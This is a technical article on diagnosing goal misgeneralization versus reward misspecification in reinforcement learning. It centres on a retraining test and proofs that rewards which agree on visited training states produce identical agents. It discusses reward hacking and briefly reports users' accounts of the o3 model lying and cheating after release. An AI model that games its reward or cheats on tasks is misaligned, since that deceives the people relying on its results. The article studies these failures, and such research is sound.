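# Retraining tests for goal misgeneralization when the intended and flawed rewards agree on every training state

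## Reward functions, training states and the retraining test

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, in situations that training did not contain, even though the training feedback was correct. Researchers contrast it with specification gaming, in which a system does well according to flawed feedback without doing what the designers wanted. The two failures can look the same from outside. One proposed way to tell them apart is to correct the feedback, retrain the system and see whether the bad behaviour returns. This retraining test is problematic when the feedback was wrong only about situations that never came up in training. This section explains the problem using vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which both failures are easiest to define.

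### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a warehouse. The environment is always in some state, which in a game is the position of every character and object. The agent observes the state and takes an action, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. Most algorithms repeat this cycle many times (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The agent's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the agent collects more reward.

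What counts is reward over the long run. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to be maximized as

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $R$ is the reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the environment and the policy. In some problems, $R$ also depends on the next state.

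An agent usually has no map of its environment from which to calculate this sum, so it works from experience. Temporal-difference learning is a simple method of this kind. The algorithm keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from each state, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The reward just received is $r$, and $s'$ is the state the agent has moved into. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the agent steps from a state with an estimate of 2 into a state with an estimate of 5 and receives a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the bracket comes to $0 + 4.5 - 2 = 2.5$, and the first state's estimate rises from 2 to 2.25. The reward function affects this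 calculation only through $r$, its value for the step the agent took.

The agent's steps depend partly on its policy and partly on exploration. An agent that always chose the action with the highest current estimated value might never discover a better one, so under a common rule called ε-greedy it picks a random action with some small probability ε. The visited states of a training run are all the states the agent enters during the run, including those it enters early on and later learns to avoid. If the reward also depends on the action and the next state, a visit includes the state, the action and the next state.

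Then training stops and people deploy the agent, often in situations that did not occur in training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assume this clean break for simplicity. They justify it partly by noting that stopping is common practice, and add that further training would not eliminate the problem, since the world keeps changing. Under this assumption, no reward affects the agent after training stops. The policy still produces an action in every new state, and that action depends on how what it learned in training generalizes.

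### Three reward functions

People specify reward functions, and they make mistakes. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The written reward is the function used in training, including the contact bonus. The intended reward is the function that would score behaviour as the designers want in every situation. Designers usually don't have the intended reward; if they did, they would have trained on it.

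In a laboratory, researchers can have both the true reward and a flawed one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) built nine flawed rewards across four environments, trained agents on them, and graded the results by the true reward. Some of the flawed rewards covered the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, for example by misjudging the relative importance of commuting time and acceleration. Others measured the right thing over too narrow a domain, a flaw that is important for what follows.

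A behavioural objective is a reward function that the trained agent acts as if it were maximizing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term for the reward that an agent appears to optimize in a new environment instead of the intended one. Observers infer this objective from the agent's behaviour, and the network may not contain any such function. More than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. For example, if an agent in a game always runs to the right, its behaviour fits a reward for moving right, and may also fit a reward for reaching a tall wall that happens to be on the right.

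Langosco and colleagues use only two functions, the intended and the behavioural objective, because they stipulate that the reward they wrote for their experiments is the reward they wanted. In other settings, the written reward, the intended reward and the behavioural objective can all differ. The designers have made a mistake if the written reward differs from the intended one. When the behavioural objective differs from the written reward, training on that reward has produced an agent that acts on something else. An agent trained on a flawed reward may still, by luck, behave as its designers hoped, at least in the situations where anyone has observed it.

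### Two kinds of failure

The standard example of goal misgeneralization is CoinRun, a simple arcade-style game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on many different computer-generated levels in which the coin always stood at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

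The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, which is why researchers distinguish this failure from a general loss of competence in new surroundings. The reward was also correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states that the agent in this case receives a reward "if and only if it collects the coin". But in training, running to the end always meant collecting the coin, and the agent learned to run to the end instead of learning to collect the coin, as the designers intended.

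Murphy's football player is the opposite case. Its written reward favours touching the ball repeatedly, so the learning succeeded and the reward was bad. Google DeepMind (2020) points out that exploiting such a loophole is a good sign for someone evaluating a learning algorithm, since the agent has found a new way to meet the stated objective, but a problem for someone who wanted the Lego blocks stacked. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly distinguishes specification gaming, which needs a flawed specification, from goal misgeneralization, which can occur with a correct one. Much of the literature calls specification gaming in reinforcement learning "reward hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still treats reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as separate bodies of work. It describes reward hacking as an agent optimizing a proxy that differs from the true reward,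 and goal misgeneralization as a deployed agent pursuing goals at odds with the training objective.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the second failure persisted even though the reward was still correct and the agent could observe it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected negative reward, because its policy was to follow the expert.

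Outside games, failures are harder to sort because outsiders seldom know what training rewarded. In *steve2152's shortform*, Steven Byrnes gives two possible explanations for the lying and cheating that users reported from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model may have been rewarded in training for getting some questions right by cheating. Or cheating may have been impossible in training, but training pushed the model to pursue results ruthlessly, which led it to cheat after release. Users would see the same behavior either way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the possibility that both problems occur at once, when an imperfectly specified goal also generalizes badly.

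The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Designers can rewrite a flawed reward. If the reward was fine, rewriting it is wasted effort, and Langosco and colleagues suggest using more varied training environments or changing the system's inductive biases. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to generalize one way rather than another when the data permit both.

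### Swapping the reward

The retraining test applies to an agent that was trained on a written reward and misbehaves in deployment. Researchers replace the suspect reward and retrain the agent to try to find out whether that reward caused the misbehavior.

1. Replace the written reward with the intended reward.
2. Keep everything else as it was: the network and its initial weights, the learning algorithm and its settings, the training environments, and the random draws made along the way.
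3. Train a new agent from the start.
4. Put the new agent into the situations in which the old one failed.

The tester attributes the failure to the original reward if it disappears after retraining with the right reward, and to the learned goal if it persists.

Murphy warns that results in reinforcement learning can vary a great deal from run to run, so two agents trained on the same reward may behave differently. If the random draws change in the second step, the tester could mistake chance variation for the effect of the new reward. Where the draws can't be controlled exactly, the tester has to train several agents on each reward and compare the groups.

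The retraining test gives the right answers in easy cases. If we replace the football player's bonus for touching the ball with a reward for winning, and the retrained player plays the game properly, then the bonus was at fault. In CoinRun, the written reward was already the intended one, so the swap changes nothing. The same training produces the same agent, which runs past the coin again, and the tester correctly concludes that the reward was not to blame. The test is appealing because nobody has to look inside the network or decide what the agent is "really" after.

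### Ngo's question about changed rewards

The idea of diagnosing a failure by imagining different training rewards goes back to Richard Ngo's 2022 essay *Outer vs inner misalignment*. In the essay's terms, outer alignment is the problem of specifying a reward function that captures human preferences, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a policy trained on that function to act according to those preferences. Specification gaming is a failure of outer alignment, and goal misgeneralization is a failure of inner alignment.

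Ngo first uses the original reward function to score a policy that behaves competently but undesirably in a new environment. The failure is outer if the score is high and inner if it is low. But Ngo notes that when the new environment is very different from the old one, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward function to it, and the classification will depend on which is chosen.

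Ngo's next attempt, "Framing 1.5", classifies failures by their causes instead. No training happens in the new environment, so how behaviour would be scored there cannot have caused the misbehaviour. The causes must be the rewards the policy received in training and its inductive biases. Both contribute to every action, so Ngo asks how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. Techniques that trace a system's outputs to particular training data might make this measurable. The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected data points had a large effect on the misbehaviour, and clearly inner if the inductive biases were so strong that hardly any change of rewards would have helped. Ngo expects outer failures to be more common where the new environment resembles the training environment, and inner failures where it is very different.

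In "Framing 2", Ngo asks the same question about goals instead of behaviour, and now understands goals as the network's internal representations of the outcomes that the policy values. A misaligned goal is an outer failure "to the extent that" different training rewards could have prevented it. More failures will therefore count as outer as designers get better at assigning rewards, for instance by basing them on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. Ngo accepts this odd consequence and considers it an advantage, because a failure that designers can trace to the rewards is easier to fix.

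The retraining test is less fine-grained than Ngo's question, which covers every change that designers might have made to the rewards and can be answered in degrees. The test involves only one change, replacing the written reward with the intended one, and gives a yes or no answer. This difference matters because replacing a reward function does not always change the rewards that an agent receives.

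### When the wall and the coin coincide

Suppose the designers of CoinRun still want the agent to collect the coin, but write a reward function that gives 10 points for reaching the wall at the right-hand end, perhaps because the wall was easier to code. In every training level the coin is against that wall, and we assume that the agent reaches both on the same step, which ends the level.

| Situation | Written reward (wall) | Intended reward (coin) |
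|---|---|---|
| Training: the agent reaches coin and wall together | 10 | 10 |
| Training: any other step | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment: the agent reaches a coin in mid-level | 0 | 10 |
| Deployment: the agent reaches the wall, with the coin elsewhere | 10 | 0 |

The situations in the last two rows are disagreement states, which means the written and intended rewards assign them different values. None of them occurs in training.

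Mistakes like this are easy to make, because a designer who has never pictured a coin in the middle of a level has no reason to check what the reward function would return there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy based on training in levels where the true goal and its proxy diverge. The paper has to assume that the reward is reliable in those levels, but it acknowledges that in practice the reward may be misspecified in exactly these corner cases.

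When someone moves the coins, the agent runs past them to the wall. This looks like specification gaming because the agent gets full reward from a reward function that is plainly wrong. It also looks like goal misgeneralization because every reward the agent received in training was one the designers would have wanted it to receive. To settle the question, a tester corrects the reward function so that it rewards reaching the coin instead of the wall, then retrains the agent on the same levels. But the coin is still against the wall in every one of those levels, so reaching the end still earns 10 points.

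## Why rewards that agree on every visited state produce the same agent

Because the corrected reward function gives the agent the same reward as the faulty one at every training step, retraining produces the same agent. This holds for any two reward functions that agree on every state visited in training, and for almost any learning algorithm. To prove this, we first list what goes into a training run.

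### Proof by induction

During training, the agent explores at random, and the environment may be random too. But a computer generates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. We can therefore treat the random numbers as a list fixed before training starts.

In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. They write the learner's strategy as a series of fixed functions, each of which takes the rewards so far and a list of random numbers and returns the next choice. They note that any strategy can be written this way.

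An environment with states needs a little more bookkeeping. Let $m_t$ stand for everything the training program holds in memory at step $t$, including the network's weights, any value estimates and any stored record of earlier steps. Let $u_t$ be the random numbers for that step. One step of training is then

$$\begin{aligned} a_t &= A(m_t, s_t, u_t) \\ s_{t+1} &= E(s_t, a_t, u_t) \\ r_t &= R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \\ m_{t+1} &= L(m_t, s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}, u_t) \end{aligned}$$

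The agent picks an action ($A$), the environment moves to a new state ($E$), the reward function returns a number ($R$), and the learning algorithm updates the memory ($L$).

Suppose we repeat the run with the intended reward $R'$ in place of the written reward $R$, keeping the initial memory, initial state and random numbers the same. We claim that if $R$ and $R'$ give equal values at every step of the original run, the new run matches the original at every step.

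The two runs match at step 0, because they start from the same memory and the same state. Suppose they still match at step $t$. Then:

1. The function $A$ has the same inputs in both runs, so the agent takes the same action.
2. The function $E$ has the same inputs, so the environment moves to the same next state.
3. The agent has now taken a step that belongs to the original run. $R$ and $R'$ agree on all such steps, so the reward is the same.
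4. The function $L$ has the same inputs, so the update is the same, and the runs match at step $t+1$.

By induction, the two training runs match to the end. The final policy depends only on the final memory, so the two agents have the same weights and behave the same way in every situation, including those that never occurred in training.

The proof assumes only that the rewards agree along the original run. It needs no assumption about where the retrained agent goes, because it shows that the retrained agent visits the same states. The proof also covers algorithms that store old steps and learn from them again later, since the stored rewards are part of $m_t$ and are equal in both runs. If training stops when the average reward passes some threshold, it stops at the same time in both runs. If the rewards are noisy, we can let $R$ depend on $u_t$ as well. The proof does require that the reward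 function affect training only through $r_t$, which rules out programs that also evaluate the reward function at states the agent never visited.

Training produces the same agent under both rewards no matter how well the agent learns or what it learns, even if it learns nothing or learns the wrong goal. The proof thus makes precise Ngo's point that rewards in a new environment cannot have caused misbehaviour there.

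If a tester reruns training with the other reward and the same seed and gets a different agent, the two rewards must have disagreed at some step of the original run. This inference requires everything else in the rerun to be identical, which is hard to achieve. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two runs can diverge even with the same reward.

### A corridor with five cells

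We can reduce the CoinRun experiment of Langosco and colleagues to an example small enough to calculate by hand. An agent moves one cell left or right at a time in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. In training it starts in cell 1, and the coin is always in cell 5. The written reward is 1 for reaching cell 5, and the intended reward is 1 for reaching the coin. All other steps earn 0, and a run ends when the agent reaches the coin or cell 5.

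The agent learns by Q-learning, a close relative of temporal-difference learning. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each combination of its own cell and a move, all of them starting at 0, and after each step it applies the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best move in the new cell. We set the learning rate $\eta$ to 0.5 and the discount $\gamma$ to 0.9. The agent takes the move with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random. Suppose these random choices take it straight to the end twice.

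On the first run, the steps out of cells 1, 2 and 3 earn no reward and lead to cells with estimates of 0, so their own estimates don't change. The step from cell 4 to cell 5 earns a reward of 1, so the estimate for moving right in cell 4 becomes $0 + 0.5\,(1 - 0) = 0.5$.

On the second run, moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, where the best move now has an estimate of 0.5. The estimate for moving right in cell 3 therefore becomes $0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0) = 0.225$. The estimate for the same move in cell 4 becomes $0.5 + 0.5\,(1 - 0.5) = 0.75$.

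| Estimate for moving right | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1, either reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2, either reward | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

This arithmetic used the reward eight times, once for each step. The reward was 0 six times and 1 twice, and the function that mentions the coin returns the same numbers as the one that mentions cell 5. Although the two functions are different, the calculation is therefore the same with either one.

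Suppose training has stopped, and we put the agent in cell 3 and the coin in cell 1. The agent compares 0.225 for moving right with 0 for moving left, so it moves right and continues to cell 5. Its first step, from cell 3 to cell 4, earns 0 under both rewards, so we have to judge that move by what follows. Under the written reward, the agent earns 1 on its second step, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, and no other behaviour would earn more. Under the intended reward it earns nothing, while two steps to the left would have been worth 0.9. Moving right is therefore the best first move under the written reward and the worst under the intended reward. If we retrain the agent under the intended reward with the same seed, we get the same table and the same walk to the right.

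The agent goes right so reliably because it stores values by its own cell and ignores where the coin is. Suppose it instead kept a separate estimate for every combination of its own cell and the coin's cell. All the estimates for a coin in cell 1 would still be 0 after training, and the agent in cell 3 would choose its first move at random. This would happen under both rewards, so the proof would still apply, but there would be no reason to say that this agent was pursuing the end of the corridor. The proof shows that the two agents match, and their inductive biases affect what they both do in a new situation.

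### The same seed and a fresh seed

So far, the rerun has used the same random numbers as the original run. This makes the condition on the rewards quite weak, because they need to agree only on the steps taken in that run.

Suppose the written reward for the corridor has a second mistake, which gives the agent 0.5 for walking into the left-hand wall from cell 1 and staying in that cell. The two straight runs above don't include that step. A tester who removes the mistake and retrains with the same seed gets an identical agent and correctly concludes that the mistake did not affect this agent.

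With a fresh seed, the mistake can trap the agent at the wall. If the agent breaks the first tie by moving left, its estimate for moving left in cell 1 rises to 0.25. This is higher than the 0 for moving right, so the agent walks into the wall again, and the estimate for moving left climbs towards 5, the value of earning 0.5 at every step forever with a discount of 0.9. Walking to the coin is worth only 0.729 from cell 1. Without further exploration, the agent never leaves. Under the intended reward, the same move would have wasted only one step.

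A conclusion about fresh seeds therefore needs a stronger condition, that the rewards agree on every step that could occur in training. The proof then applies separately to each possible list of random numbers. Individual agents will still differ from seed to seed, but the probability of ending up with each possible agent is the same under both rewards. If a tester trains twenty agents on each reward and more agents in one group skip the coin, the difference is due to chance.

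This fresh-seed condition is hard to meet when the agent explores. Under the ε-greedy rule, every sequence of moves has some probability, so the rewards must agree on everything the agent could reach in the training levels within the length of a run, even by clumsy behaviour that the finished agent would never show. The example of the wall and the coin still meets the condition, because no seed can separate the two in the training levels.

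Rerunning the same seed helps determine whether a mistake in the reward caused one agent's failure, but determining whether the reward function is safe to use again requires quite a few fresh seeds.

### When disagreements are rare

Real level generators have bugs, and real training data contain odd cases. Suppose the coin very rarely appears in the middle of a level. The two rewards then disagree on some states that training could include, but the proof still applies to any run that never visits those states.

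We can pair each run under the written reward with a run under the intended reward that uses the same random numbers. By induction, the two runs are identical until they first reach a disagreement state, after which they may differ. So the two finished agents can differ only if the runs reached a disagreement state. We call this event $D$.

Take any property that a finished agent might have, such as skipping the coin in a particular test. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent trained on the written reward has this property, and $p'$ the probability for the intended reward. If $p$ is larger than $p'$, then in some of the pairs the first agent must have the property while its partner lacks it, and the probability of such a pair is at least $p - p'$. But partners differ only when $D$ happens. The same reasoning applies if $p'$ is larger, so

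$$|p - p'| \le P(D)$$

for every property. The largest such gap, over all properties, is the total variation distance between the two distributions of trained agents, and it too is at most $P(D)$.

To put a number on $P(D)$, suppose that in each episode the chance of reaching a disagreement state is at most $q$, given that no earlier episode has reached one. The proviso matters because the agent changes as it learns. It wanders more in early episodes than in late ones, and once it has met a disagreement its later behaviour may be quite different. We need to bound the chance only up to that point. Over $N$ episodes,

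$$P(D) \le 1 - (1-q)^N \le Nq$$

With $q$ at one in a million and 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 1%. If 95% of the agents trained on the written reward skip the coin, then between 94% and 96% of those trained on the intended reward also skip it. The retraining test has almost no power to detect a difference this small. A tester would have to train about 8,000 agents on each reward to detect a difference of one percentage point with ordinary statistical reliability.

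With ten million episodes, the simple bound $Nq$ comes to 10, which is no constraint on a probability. The more exact expression gives 99.995%, which is hardly better. The two groups of agents could still behave alike, because a run of that length would contain only about ten disagreements. Those might leave no visible trace in the finished agent's behaviour, or they might correct it. Which happens depends on the learning algorithm, and researchers have to find out by experiment, including a small share of what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls distinguishing levels in training.

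The bound is also loose because partners can have different weights and still make the same decisions. In a neural network, one different reward can shift nearly every weight by a tiny amount, so the partners' weights stop matching immediately. The gap in behaviour should therefore be smaller than the gap in weights.

Cryptographers use the same argument to prove that ciphers are secure. In *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, Bellare and Rogaway consider two programs that an attacker can query, and a flag called *bad* that stays on once set. The programs are "identical-until-bad" if their code differs only in what runs after the flag is set. Their fundamental lemma states that an attacker's advantage in telling the two programs apart is at most the probability that the flag is set. They use it to show that encrypting three times with separate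 keys is more secure than encrypting once or twice. With the key and block sizes of DES, and treating the cipher as ideal, an attacker has little advantage before making about $2^{78}$ queries. Shoup's tutorial *Sequences of games* (2004) states a similar lemma using conditional probabilities instead of code.

To apply the lemma to training, we can treat the reward function as a program and the learning algorithm as the attacker that queries it at every step. The written and intended rewards run the same code until the agent reaches a disagreement state, which sets the flag. The lemma holds even for an attacker designed to detect the difference between the two programs, so it also holds for a learning algorithm, which isn't designed to do that.

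Bellare and Rogaway also prove that both programs set the flag with the same probability, whatever they do afterward. Training is therefore equally likely to reach a disagreement state under the written and the intended reward, and a tester can estimate that probability from the records of the original training runs before retraining anything. The tester needs to know what the intended reward would have been at each recorded step, which may be the hard part.

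### How much information the rewards carry

The bound above treats every disagreement, however small, as the worst case. This is too strict when rewards are noisy. If a reward varies by a point from one visit to the next, any algorithm will struggle to detect an error of a tenth of a point in a few visits. Bandit theory gives an exact measure of this difficulty.

It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its measure. For two probability distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is 0 when the distributions are the same, and it grows as samples from P become easier to tell from samples from Q.

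Take two bandit problems with the same options but different payoffs. Let $\nu_a$ be the distribution of payoffs for option $a$ in one problem and $\lambda_a$ the distribution in the other. Run the same learner on both and compare the complete histories of choices and payoffs, whose distributions we write $P_\nu$ and $P_\lambda$. The divergence decomposition, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) states it, is

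$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\nu \,\|\, P_\lambda) = \sum_a \mathbb{E}_\nu[N_a]\;\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a \,\|\, \lambda_a)$$

$N_a$ is the number of times the learner tries option $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the average over runs of the first problem. The formula holds for any stopping rule that depends only on what has happened so far, as long as the average length of a run and the divergence for each option are finite.

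Each option's contribution to the total divergence is its own divergence multiplied by the expected number of times the learner tries it. An option that the learner never tries contributes nothing, however different its payoffs are in the two problems. If the problems differ in only one option, dividing the total divergence by that option's divergence gives the expected number of times the learner tries it.

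Garivier and colleagues turn the decomposition into a limit on anything one might compute from the history. Let $Z$ be a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of tries that went to one option. Then

$$\sum_a \mathbb{E}_\nu[N_a]\;\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a, \lambda_a) \;\ge\; \mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_\nu[Z],\, \mathbb{E}_\lambda[Z]\big)$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $x$ and $y$. They use this to show how slowly any learner must improve. A strategy that does well on every bandit problem has to keep returning to each option that looks inferior, a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the length of the run. Otherwise it could not rule out that the option is really the best one.

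A similar inequality holds for agents in environments with states. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) gives a version for two environments that differ only in their rewards and whose states change without randomness. It sums over combinations of state and action at each stage of an episode, and uses expected visits instead of expected tries. *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs* (2021) gives a version in which the rules for moving between states may also differ, which adds a second divergence for each combination. The retraining test doesn't change those rules, so the second divergence is 0.

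If the written and intended rewards differ only in states the original training never visits, every term in the sum is 0. Then $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ is also 0, so $x = y$. Every outcome of training, including the outcome that the finished agent skips the coin, therefore has the same probability under both rewards. This argument gives the same result as the fresh-seed one, and it also depends only on which states training visits under the written reward.

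Where the rewards differ at visited states, the inequality gives a useful bound if there is enough noise. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* notes that for rewards with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is the squared difference in average reward divided by $2\sigma^2$. Suppose the two rewards differ by 0.1 at one state, the noise has variance 1, and the agent visits the state an average of twice per training run. The sum in the inequality is then $2 \times 0.01/2 = 0.01$. Since $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)$ is always at least $2(x-y)^2$, the probability of any outcome differs by at most about 7 percentage points between the two rewards. The bound from paired runs would be of little use here, because most runs may well visit the state.

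For rewards without noise, the paired runs are more informative than the inequality. Two different fixed numbers are perfectly distinguishable, so their divergence is infinite. Even a one-in-a-million chance of visiting a state where the rewards differ makes the sum infinite, and the inequality then rules nothing out. The paired runs still give 1%. Rewards that a program computes from the state of a game usually have no noise, while human ratings are noisier.

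### Rewards that the agent never observes

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) also study rewards that exist but that the agent cannot see, in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. They imagine a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no negative feedback, but the spill is just as undesirable. In their model, the environment always generates a reward, and a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent observes it.

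*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) defines two monitored processes that differ only in the environment's reward as indistinguishable if, whatever policy the agent follows, every possible record of states, actions and observed rewards, of any length, is equally probable under both. No method of exploration could therefore help an agent tell the two rewards apart. This definition is stricter than the fresh-seed condition, which concerns only what one training procedure could encounter.

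Kazemipour and colleagues point out that if even one reward is never observable, no algorithm can guarantee that it will find an optimal policy, and they class the process as unsolvable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) instead counts a process as solvable if some single policy is optimal under all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart. This more lenient definition suits the retraining test better, because a hidden mistake does no damage if it could never change which behaviour is best. In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, the written reward makes it best to go right from cell 3, but the intended reward makes it best to go left, so no policy is optimal under both.

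The robot is in the room when it spills the water but gets no feedback, whereas the corridor agent never sees a coin in cell 1 during training. This difference doesn't matter for learning the reward, because neither agent observes the reward for the state in question. Kazemipour and colleagues list training that fails to cover every state among the reasons why some rewards may never be observable.

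They also show that if each try reveals its payoff only with probability $\rho$, the number of tries a learner needs in the worst case grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this. A payoff revealed once in a million tries takes about a million times as long to learn as one revealed every time. This result is the learner's counterpart to the rare-disagreement bound. If a tester retrains for 10,000 episodes on a reward that differs from the old one in one episode per million, the algorithm has almost no chance to detect the difference.

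Where the agent has no rewards to go on, something else has to determine what it does. Kazemipour and colleagues use a pessimistic algorithm, which first tries to observe every reward it can and then treats those it has never observed as the worst possible. In their example, an agent can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it can never observe, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. After enough attempts, it stops going left and takes the gold.

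This is a sensible rule when a known good option is available. When the coin is in cell 1, the agent has no such option, because training gave it no rewards for any level of that kind. Pessimism then assigns the same low value to every step, so all policies are equally good. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a process hopeless if any policy at all could turn out to be optimal, and gives the example of a process in which the agent never observes any reward. More exploration would not help the corridor agent, since no sequence of moves in a training level puts the coin in cell 1, so somebody would have to change the levels.

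## When reward values at unvisited states still affect the agent

So far we have assumed that the learning algorithm evaluates the reward function only for steps the agent took. Some algorithms also evaluate it for steps the agent never took, so two reward functions that agree on every visited state can produce different agents. The agents are guaranteed to be the same if the reward functions agree on all consulted values, which are the reward values the algorithm reads. The proof needs only a small change. If every evaluation so far has returned the same number under both reward functions, the algorithm's memory is the same in both runs, so it evaluates the same step next and again gets the same number.

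An agent can also visit states whose rewards the program never reads, and errors in those rewards have no effect. A tester who wants to know whether swapping the reward could matter should therefore check the program's calls to the reward function, because the agent's path can include states whose rewards are never read and leave out states whose rewards are.

### Planners that score imagined states

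Some agents choose actions by planning. They predict where several sequences of actions would lead, and use the reward function to score the predictions.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 3 of the corridor, with the usual coin worth 1 in cell 5. The designers also want it to collect a gem worth 2 in cell 1, but they left the gem out of the written reward. Reaching either object ends the run. A planner that knows the layout and looks two moves ahead scores moving right twice at 0.9 and moving left twice at 0, so it always goes right. The written and intended rewards agree on every step it takes. Under the intended reward, moving left twice scores $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so swapping the rewards changes the planner's first move. A Q-learning agent whose random early moves took it right every time would not change, because its program never reads the reward for cell 1.

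In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) built planners of this kind for simulated walking and swimming robots. They trained a network on data from random movements to predict how a robot's state changes after each action. At every time step, the planner generates many random sequences of actions, predicts the resulting states, adds up the rewards for each sequence and carries out the first action of the best one. When the network learns only from random movements, the reward function affects planning but not training. Nagabandi and colleagues point out that changing the reward function at run time can therefore give the robot a new task without retraining. They also tried training the network further on data that included the planner's own steps. In that version, the reward for a predicted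 state can affect which data the network learns from next.

Other agents practise in imagined states, where their rewards come from a learned predictor instead of the written reward function. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. Dreamer 4 learns from the recordings to predict what will happen in the game and what reward will follow. It then trains its policy on imagined play, using the predicted rewards.

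The written reward affects this process only through the recorded rewards. If the intended reward gives the same values for the recordings, retraining with the same seed produces the same predictor, imagined scores and policy, even if the policy trains in thousands of imagined states where the two reward functions disagree. The predictor may be badly wrong about those states, and swapping the reward would not correct its errors.

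### Experience relabelled with new goals

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box or a puck to a target position. The reward was −1 at every step until the object was close enough to the target, so at first the robot had almost nothing to learn from. Their algorithm therefore stores each step a second time with a different target, such as the place where the object ended up, and recalculates the reward for that target. In a simple test of flipping bits to match a target string, a standard algorithm could handle strings of up to 13 bits, and with this relabelling it could handle 50.

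The policy takes the target as an input, so relabelling a step with a new target creates a situation the agent was never in. Suppose the written reward has a bug that affects only targets near the edge of the table, and the trainers never set such a target. When the robot accidentally knocks the box to the edge, the algorithm makes the edge the new target and gets a faulty reward value. Swapping the written reward for the intended one would change the agent from the first update that uses this step.

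In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) score every step for every goal. Their version of the game Craftax has 512 goals, including collecting wood and standing next to a furnace, and a single network estimates values for all of them. The method assumes that the program can compute the reward for any goal at any step. A mistake in one goal's reward can therefore affect training even if nobody tells the agent to pursue that goal. Because the goals share most of the network's weights, the mistake could also change how the agent pursues the other 511.

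### Questions about hypothetical behaviour

If the reward comes from a person's judgment, the program gets it by asking the person. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem to explain why the choice of questions matters. A person at the controls of a train can let it run on or divert it to another track. One possible reward function counts only the people harmed, and another forbids actively harming someone. The two functions agree when one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. A program that asks only about such common cases can't determine which function the person has in mind.

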